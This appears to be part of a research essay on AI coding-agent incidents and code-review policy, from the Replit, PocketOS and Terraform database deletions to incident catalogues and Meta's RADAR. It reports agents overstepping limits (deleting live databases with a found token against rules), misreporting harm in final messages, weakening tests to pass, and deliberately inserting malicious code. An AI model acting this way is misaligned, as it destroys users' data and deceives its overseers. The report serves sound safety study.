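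Terraform already managed the course platform. Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so when Claude ran Terraform, it started to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run, and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

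Meanwhile Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it a day later.

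A reviewer could have caught this mistake in the Terraform plan, but again not in the diff. Terraform lists what it will delete and waits for confirmation, unless someone tells it to skip that step, and the course database would have been on the list. Grigorev had caught the first mistake about an hour earlier by reading such a list. Deletion protection on the database would also have stopped the command. He has since switched it on, and now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

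Fortune (2026) identifies a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. Grigorev blames himself for leaving Terraform commands to the agent and for never fully testing his backups. One could also blame the decision to put two websites in one setup. A person made that architectural choice against the agent's advice, so the case counts against the view that human attention to architecture is enough.

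### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login error during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the live database and Railway's backups of it, so the request deleted both.

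The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies no longer had bookings for. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), Railway later recovered the data from its own backups and changed its service to delay deletions.

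A plan written before the task would not have mentioned the deletion, because the agent decided on it during the task. A person who had to approve each command might have stopped it. A review of permissions might have missed the risk, because Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway did not limit tokens by operation or by environment. This resembles an interface fault, because the customer and the provider had different ideas of what a token was for. Finding it would have required testing the token or studying Railway's system, since a list of tokens and their purposes would have shown nothing wrong.

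Cursor's rules and the project's own rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unasked. Jarmak (2026) makes the general point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in a prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities. Crane wrote little more than a day after the loss and blames Cursor and Railway, so the account is more useful for its sequence of events than for its judgment of who was at fault.

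### Reviewing authority once instead of every command

Approval of each command might have prevented all three losses, but people tend to switch it off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who switched it off because the confirmations interrupted their work. Their machines also held credentials for live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. The company lost nothing because both were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, but no control in the setup distinguished scratch tables from customer tables.

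Salomon and colleagues work for a security company, and their anonymous example does not show how common such setups are. Their argument still helps in dividing up a reviewer's time. The dangerous combination of credentials and missing approvals lasts from one task to the next, so a team can find and remove it once. Removing the agent's access to the live password protects every later run until somebody changes the setup, whereas the same time spent on the specification of a refund feature protects only that feature.

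### What the collections of incidents count

Three incidents cannot show how often agents cause harm in this way. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected a larger sample from GitHub, where users report problems with AI coding tools. They started with 16,586 reports, had three language models pick out 789 candidates, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. One report can have several labels, so these figures overlap:

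| Kind of failure | Reports |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destructive operation | 134 |
| Got around an access restriction | 100 |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence | 86 |
| Exposed passwords or other secrets | 44 |
| Wrote insecure code | 41 |
| Made the architecture worse | 25 |
| Made individual pieces of code worse, for example with dead code | 7 |

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical. Their severity scale puts maintainability problems at level 2 of 5 by definition and reserves level 5 for immediate, irreversible harm, so a bad design that slows a team down for years would count as low. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that the worst harm comes from what agents do and that bad design matters little.

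The choice of source matters even more. The reports come from the issue trackers of 13 AI models and tools, and many are from Claude Code's. People use these trackers to complain about an agent's behaviour. If the online shop found its discount fault, it would fix its own program and probably never tell Anthropic. Al Hasan and Biswas also left out functional bugs that had no operational impact. The ratio of 134 destructive operations to 25 architectural problems is therefore a poor guide to how much harm each causes.

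Some destructive operations were visible in the diff. In one of the worst reports, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues incidents involving AI agents of all kinds. Of 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026, 199 met the criteria for inclusion. Somebody suffered real harm in 72 of these, and 62 of the 72 had no attacker. The most common causes were action on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23), and powerful actions with no check to limit them (21). Across all 199 incidents, an agent acted on the wrong target in 25, and 21 of those involved coding agents.

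*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records, including some for robots and other physical machines. Of these records, 92 are failures without an attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Among the 81 harmful records of generative AI systems that acted themselves, 34 are failures without an attacker and 44 are attacks. That 34 of 81 is a much lower proportion than Wang's 62 of 72, probably because the two catalogues have different rules for what to include. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against reading their counts as failure rates, since nobody knows how many agent runs went well.

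Wang's rules for including events also produce part of the apparent pattern in the numbers. An event qualifies only if an agent's action through a tool caused the harm or achieved an attacker's goal. If an agent wrote the double-refund fault, a person approved it, and the shop lost a million euros, the event would probably not qualify. The catalogue therefore shows that severe harm occurs outside the diff, mostly without an attacker, but it can't be used to compare that harm with the harm from merged code.

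### Rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard

Reports of incidents usually name a cause that nobody has tested. Wang and colleagues tested such causes by rebuilding incidents offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blames and a matched control without it. Everything else stays the same. The effect of the hazard is then

P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

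In a simulated version of the Replit incident, an agent works under a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. The project's tests recreate the executives table in the configured database, which is the live one, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. After each run, a program counts the remaining records, so the result does not depend on the agent's account. The models erased the live records in about half of the runs where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control runs.

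A control is useful only if the two versions differ only in the hazard. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing the files, tools and prompts, and by running a deliberately reckless script in both versions. The script had to cause harm in the version with the hazard and none in the control. Seven of the rebuilt incidents that produced harm failed the comparison, so some of the difference in harm between their two versions may come from other changes in the control.

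Across 108 rebuilt versions of 96 incidents, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between models. For anyone deciding what to review, this is a reason to look at the agent's environment before its model.

The rates do not apply to everyday work, because every run started next to a known hazard. Newer models may also do better. On 63 of the incidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Finished products were also safer in some well-known cases. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each went through ten destructive incidents three times. Both asked for permission in the Replit case, and neither repeated the `terraform destroy` mistake. But in one case both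 failed every time by copying a folder of iCloud placeholders, which stand in for files stored online, and then deleting the originals.

Wang and colleagues then took the rebuilt incidents that each model had repeated most often and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Runs with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note on an unrelated matter after each tool output | 83–98% |
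| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| A safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| The safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The last row gives some support to reviewing specifications. A person who reads the task description before the run and adds "test against the temporary database" can prevent some harm that no diff would show. Repeating a prohibition prevented much less harm. Wang and colleagues identified a cause for 118 harmful runs. In 94 of them, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard.

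Requiring approval was more reliable. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, none of the five models did any harm in 27 runs each. However, more work was left unfinished. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 26% of its tasks with confirmation and 40% without any defence. The simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, and a tired developer may be less strict.

These experiments also cast doubt on the "confession" that made the PocketOS case famous. Agents often misreport what they have done. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful runs, its final message omitted or denied the harm. Wang and colleagues therefore ignored agents' explanations when they looked for causes, and there is little reason to trust an agent's apology more than its other reports.

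### What decides how much data is lost

The damage from an agent's mistake depends on what the database allows and what somebody can restore. Kaya and colleagues first ran a test without an agent, in which a script applied 22 typical mistakes they had written, such as deleting a table or changing every row instead of one, to four common databases. With the minimum backups the databases' makers recommend, they recovered every protected row.

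Six small language models then worked on tasks with hidden hazards in nine databases. Without special precautions, the share of runs with permanent data loss ranged from 0% in Cassandra, which saves a copy before it deletes a table, to 15% in MySQL and SQLite. Across models, the share ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%. In more than half of the runs with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of one table.

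Restricting the agents' permissions gave only partial protection. The recommended settings stopped agents from deleting whole tables in most of the databases, but an agent that has to edit orders usually needs permission to delete rows. In PostgreSQL, MySQL and two others, the loss of original rows hardly changed. In 24 of 4,032 runs with restricted permissions, an agent also found and used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table, much as the agent at PocketOS used the stray token.

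The models were far smaller than those companies use for coding, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. The results with scripted mistakes do not have this problem. In the model of one review hour, a tested backup lowers *h*, the harm per fault, for every mistake that destroys data, including those no reviewer would have found. It does not reduce the harm from money the shop has already paid out. Kaya and colleagues note that in all three incidents the data survived in a place the agent could not reach.

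### Damage from code that agents wrote

Detailed public accounts of outages caused by agent-written code are much rarer than accounts of deleted databases. Al Hasan and Biswas describe some user reports that come close. In the clearest one, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service on Cloudflare, which runs programs on its own servers. The agent added a storage library without checking that it works there, called the work complete, and pushed the code before the developer had checked it. The service crashed, and the developer had to return to the previous version.

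These are some of the reported failures, sorted by level:

| What the agent did | Level | Could a person see it in a diff? |
|---|---|---|
| Added a library that does not run on Cloudflare | Interface | Yes, if they know what Cloudflare supports |
| Silenced an error by turning off the code that checks data | Line | Yes |
| Wrote database queries that attackers can manipulate | Line | Yes, and scanners look for this pattern |
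| Set up a $375-a-month database for 35 MB of data | Specification, since nobody had set a budget | Only if the project's files describe the database |
| Sent passwords from a local file to an outside service | Authority | No |

Al Hasan and Biswas picked these cases as illustrations, so the number at each level doesn't show how often failures occur there. The cases show that an agent's code can do harm at a high or a low level. There was no review in the Cloudflare case, so the outage is a reason to have one but doesn't show which level it should target.

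### Which failures people hear about

A deleted database makes a good story because it happens in seconds, the victim notices at once, and one command is plainly to blame. Other damage takes longer to notice. The database that cost $375 a month ran for six months before the developer saw a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. If a design makes every later change a little slower, that cost may never appear on a bill.

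Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause ten deletions that cost €100,000 each and 1,000 slow design faults that cost €5,000 each. If eight of the deletions and two of the design faults become public, deletions make up 80% of the known incidents but only 17% of the harm. With real figures, the opposite could just as well be true. We can't tell from the catalogues, because nobody has counted the slow faults.

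Companies also have little reason to publish their failures, and Al Hasan and Biswas expect public reports to underrepresent them. Journalists can wrongly blame agents. One headline said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model. Their catalogue lists 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Wider use of agents, more dangerous agents or more attentive journalists would each produce such a rise.

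### Harmful code inserted on purpose

In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project. Agents can therefore introduce faults deliberately as well as by accident, and a deliberate fault can be anywhere reviewers no longer check.

An attacker may not need to touch the project's own code. In 13 of the rebuilt incidents, the agent installed or used a malicious component, such as a mail tool that secretly added a recipient to every message. The five models did harm in 49% to 73% of these runs, the highest rates for any cause. In one case, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 runs when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the tool's description, which changes whenever the description does. A new component may appear in a diff as a single line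 with a plausible name, which is a good reason for a person to check each new component.

For the rest of the code, unpredictable checks are better than a fixed rule. If someone who can recognise harmful code reads a random tenth of the changes that would otherwise go unread, one harmful change has a 90% chance of escaping detection, but ten separate ones have only a 35% chance of all escaping. Limiting the agent's authority protects less here than it did against deleted databases, because once the shop merges the code, the code runs with the shop's own access to customers' data and the bank.

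## How developers and companies now divide the work of review

Many developers say they have already moved their reviews to a higher level of abstraction. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. They interviewed 24 developers, most with unusually heavy review loads. In July and August 2026 they also emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and used 2,590 of the responses.

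### What reviewers say has changed

Each respondent saw only part of the survey. Of the 322 who answered the questions about their role, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees gave two reasons for the shift: AI tools fix small mistakes before a person looks, and there is too much code to review in detail. The second reason shows that reviewers are short of time, but not that reviewing design prevents the most harm.

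*From Code Review to Code Critique* sorted 2,000 human comments from reviews at Meta that had led to changes in the code. Only 3.6% were about design, compared with 44.4% about correctness and reliability and 19.1% about security. Among 2,000 comments by Meta's AI reviewer, 16.2% were about design and 2.0% about security. Meta is a different company, and its reviewers may settle design questions in conversation. Still, the 71% reflects how reviewers see their work, and a count of their comments might look quite different.

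Teams also seem to discuss design later than they used to. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% of respondents said that authors discuss design with them less before submitting a change, and 20% disagreed. Interviewees explained that an agent can build a prototype so quickly that people often don't judge the design until the code exists.

Respondents also compared the problems they see in pull requests with those they saw before AI-assisted coding:

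| Problem | See it at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Author cannot explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Code is subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Code breaks architectural or stylistic conventions | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Description lacks needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

These reviewers report that subtly incorrect code has become more common but code that breaks conventions has not. This is mild evidence against the idea that agents write sound lines of code but design badly. However, the survey question combined architecture with style, and "subtly incorrect" doesn't specify the level of abstraction at which the code is wrong. One interviewee said that an AI's fix for one problem in a mail program broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, and that the team noticed only after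 the merge. That may well have been an interface fault. The survey also leaves out any faults the reviewers didn't notice.

### What reviewers find helpful

Respondents chose up to two strategies that had helped most among those they had used or seen in use. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own change before submitting it (27%), followed by telling reviewers what the author intended (26%), writing down unwritten knowledge about the code (19%), having management encourage review (16%) and requiring a change to be finished before anyone reviews it (15%).

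This ranking favours common strategies because people could choose only the ones they knew. Just 12% had come across training or knowledge-sharing sessions about review, yet 10% put them in their top two.

To save attention, 57% of respondents had become more selective about what they look at within a pull request, 40% sorted their queue by importance, and 36% judged a change's risk before deciding how closely to read it. In addition, 34% set aside more time and 30% reviewed a smaller part of the codebase. Newman and colleagues estimated how likely each of eight such strategies was to rank first. The estimates ran from 9% to 16% with overlapping margins of error, so the survey doesn't show whether selecting by risk works better than, for example, taking more time.

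The answers about AI review show why reported benefits need checking. Of those asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because developers with the longest queues are most likely to try such tools. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4's reviews did not help developers find more of the planted flaws. Newman and colleagues say they measured perceived helpfulness, not effectiveness.

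### A person reviews every change

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, wants a person to review and approve every change an AI writes. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells reviewers to look at every changed file and never to approve a change from its description alone. One reason is that agents often edit files outside their task, such as build settings, and reviewers who focus on the task miss these edits. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work but gives no figures.

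Another reason is that agents sometimes make a failing test pass by weakening it. In the shop, an agent might replace a check that the refund equals €60 with a check that there is some refund. OWASP also wants a named developer to be responsible for each change, and does not accept an AI's approval as a substitute. Defra, the UK's environment department, likewise calls human review essential in its guidance, and requires a second reviewer for security-critical code.

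Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, voted on its own policy in August 2026, and the proposal called "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable*. Under the text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output, because whoever submits a contribution is responsible for it. A contributor's own review is enough to satisfy this text, although Newman and colleagues describe Debian as requiring human review of every pull request. Contributors also don't have to disclose that they used AI, so a maintainer can't tell who or what wrote a change, as Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out.

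Neither OWASP nor Debian offers data on whether its policy prevents harm, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often people follow such a rule in 2,135 public repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. For those with such signs, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. A rule that someone must review everything therefore seems hardest to follow where agents produce the most code.

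### People review the plan before the code exists

Jain wants people to catch a bad plan before an agent turns it into code. One engineering manager interviewed by Newman and colleagues asks the team to write a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it, and to submit it with the code. The manager finds that this makes the code easier for colleagues to approach. Neither Jain nor the manager has compared the harm from changes with and without a reviewed plan.

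Meta has tested a related system, but it works on existing code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* describes ARCTIC, which uses the developer's conversation with the agent and documents such as the task description to infer what the developer wanted. A model separately describes in words what the code does, and another step compares the two and scores the "drift" from 0 to 100, counting both ignored instructions and risky changes that nobody requested. ARCTIC shows authors their stated intent while they review their own work, which combines the two most popular strategies in the Microsoft survey.

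Engineers approved 101 of the 112 ARCTIC statements of intent they rated. Authors who saw a drift score reduced the drift by 5.76 points more than other authors. However, they had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with. A second statistical test also fell just short of significance.

If the drift is low and ARCTIC finds no risky code, the author can approve the change without a colleague. Meta has attributed no defects to such changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The higher revert rate is a reason to be cautious about the absence of reported defects. The paper describes the rate as acceptable for an early trial but does not give the number of changes behind it.

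Low drift also doesn't mean that the developer asked for the right thing. The shop's code would get a perfect score despite the discount fault, so someone who knows about the discounts still has to read the statement of intent.

### Riskier changes get more review

Under a third policy, a change's estimated risk determines how much review it gets, whatever its level of abstraction. The largest example is RADAR, Meta's system for automatically approving low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues say it is meant to save people's attention for changes that need judgement.

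RADAR first checks where a change came from. It excludes code that falls under financial reporting rules, for example, and an agent's standard instructions for a task qualify only if the resulting changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Depending on the source and the department, the change may have to be among the safest 5%, 20% or 50%. A language model then reads the code. It can approve the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. Changes with any sign of a logic error, a security flaw or a major restructuring go to a person.

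If a bot's change passes, it goes live after a delay, during which a person can still stop it. Developers can release their own passing changes at once, and a colleague reviews each change afterwards unless it meets even stricter conditions.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. The changes it reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. These ratios mostly show that RADAR picks safe changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one in the other 90%, even if people reviewed both groups in the same way. RADAR selects more strictly than that, so some of the remaining difference would also exist without RADAR's review.

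A fairer test would take changes that RADAR would approve, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare the harm from each half, but Adams and colleagues did not do this. Experts did examine RADAR's incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, but such judgements are easier to make in hindsight. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the actual saving is unclear.

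The approach fits the model of one review hour well, because it is meant to estimate the harm a change could do. A one-line edit to the shop's refund rule could need human review, while a thousand lines of new tests might not. The main weakness is the definition of risk. Meta trained its model mostly to predict production incidents, so it may give a low score to a fault that overpays customers unnoticed for a year, or to a design that slows every later change.

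### Nobody has to read the code

StrongDM, a security software company, goes furthest. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy, the company's technology chief, argues that since late 2024 agents have been able to work on long tasks without accumulating errors. The rule began as a hunch, and the first results were poor. Agents cheated on narrow tests, for instance by writing code that always returned "true".

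StrongDM writes "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase so that the agent can't rewrite them to suit its code. A language model judges what share of the program's runs would satisfy a user. The company also built copies of services such as Slack and Jira, and can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. People still shape the scenarios, so StrongDM has in effect moved human attention to the specification. McCarthy publishes no figures on defects or incidents.

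*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a small OpenAI team that built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. The work came to about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests. People on the team may review changes but do not have to. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that agents produce far more than people can read, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produces less.

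The OpenAI team's engineers divided each part of the product into fixed layers, and automatic checks block any change that makes one layer depend on another in a forbidden way. Even so, agents copied bad patterns already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they turned their preferences into written rules and had agents look for violations. Most of the resulting repairs take a person less than a minute to review.

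Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, but Lopopolo gives no defect or incident rates and says that nobody knows how coherent the design will remain over several years. According to Tessl's *Harness Engineering*, he finds it easier to build first and work out the specification from the result than to start with a finished one.

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) makes the general case for this policy, arguing that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply and that making people approve everything agents write neither scales nor provides real assurance. The strain on reviewers supports his point about scale, but AI review also provides limited assurance, since the best AI reviewers in CR-Bench-v2 missed about two thirds of the defects. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's rule upsets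 how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that regulators are not prepared for it. Requiring a human owner, as OWASP does, would settle who is responsible, although an owner who has not read the code can do little more than accept the blame.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

The company whose technology chief ordered a doubling of merged pull requests moved partway towards this policy. He and his colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests by its 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and each reviewer's load doubled.

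| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly. If human review had been preventing many obvious failures, such a large reduction in review should have raised that share. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

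Reverts are a weak measure of harm, though. They can become more common while their share of pull requests falls, because total pull requests can grow faster. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose by about 40% as pull requests rose by about 80%. Many faults also never lead to a revert even when people notice them. If the shop discovered its discount fault, a developer would probably correct the line in a new pull request instead of reverting the old one.

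Bug-fix pull requests, which would include that repair, grew to 2.6 times their earlier number per developer, faster than pull requests overall. The study doesn't show whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository, but this is a rough test because He and colleagues did not know which files each change touched. The study has no data on incidents, maintainability or the level at which faults arose.

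### Whether people can judge a design if they stop reading the code

Reviewers learn about a system by reading changes to its code. If they stop, they may lose the knowledge they need to judge its design, and high-level review would then get worse the longer a team relied on it.

The model of one review hour leaves this out, because it counts only the harm prevented in the current change. In its first example, a reviewer needs 15 minutes on average to find a specification fault. If a reviewer who no longer knows the system needs 30, spending 50 minutes on the specification would prevent 81% of the harm there instead of 96%. The difference is about 0.18 units of harm per change, nearly as much as the 0.2 units that all the line-level faults in the example would cause without any human review. Reading some code could therefore be worthwhile even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong with it.

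Several findings support the worry. In the Microsoft survey, respondents more often encountered authors who could not explain their own changes, and 62% said review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring. One interviewee, who had built an AI reviewer, did not want it to run unattended because reviewing was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product. He et al. also cite Martin-Lopez et al., who found that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of the code and their sense of ownership. According to a losing proposal in Debian's vote, newcomers who depend on language models never learn the project's methods, so they can't replace experienced members who leave.

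Other evidence is more reassuring. When Newman and colleagues asked whether review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, too small a difference to support a conclusion. Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help, and found no sign that it was harder to maintain. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR's effect on the spread of knowledge is acceptable so far, because the changes it approves differ from those people usually review. They mention an analysis of this but give no figures, and they warn that this may change as RADAR approves more.

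None of this work tests the objection directly. Borg's experiment tested whether people can work with AI-assisted code, not whether they judge designs worse after months without reading code. A direct test would have some reviewers read code regularly while others saw only plans and summaries, and later have both groups review designs with planted flaws.

OpenAI's team keeps plans, design decisions and known weaknesses in the repository, where agents can find them, so that the work depends less on what people remember. This would help the shop's agent if someone had written down that all refunds must go through payments. But a person has to know the rule before they can write it down, and has to notice when it no longer suits the business.

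Experienced reviewers may also be relying on knowledge they gained earlier. Only 209 people in the Microsoft survey, or 8%, had never reviewed code before AI-written changes became common. Newman and colleagues say it is largely unknown whether such reviewers develop the same understanding of a codebase, so a company that stops reading code today may not see the full effect until its current reviewers have left.
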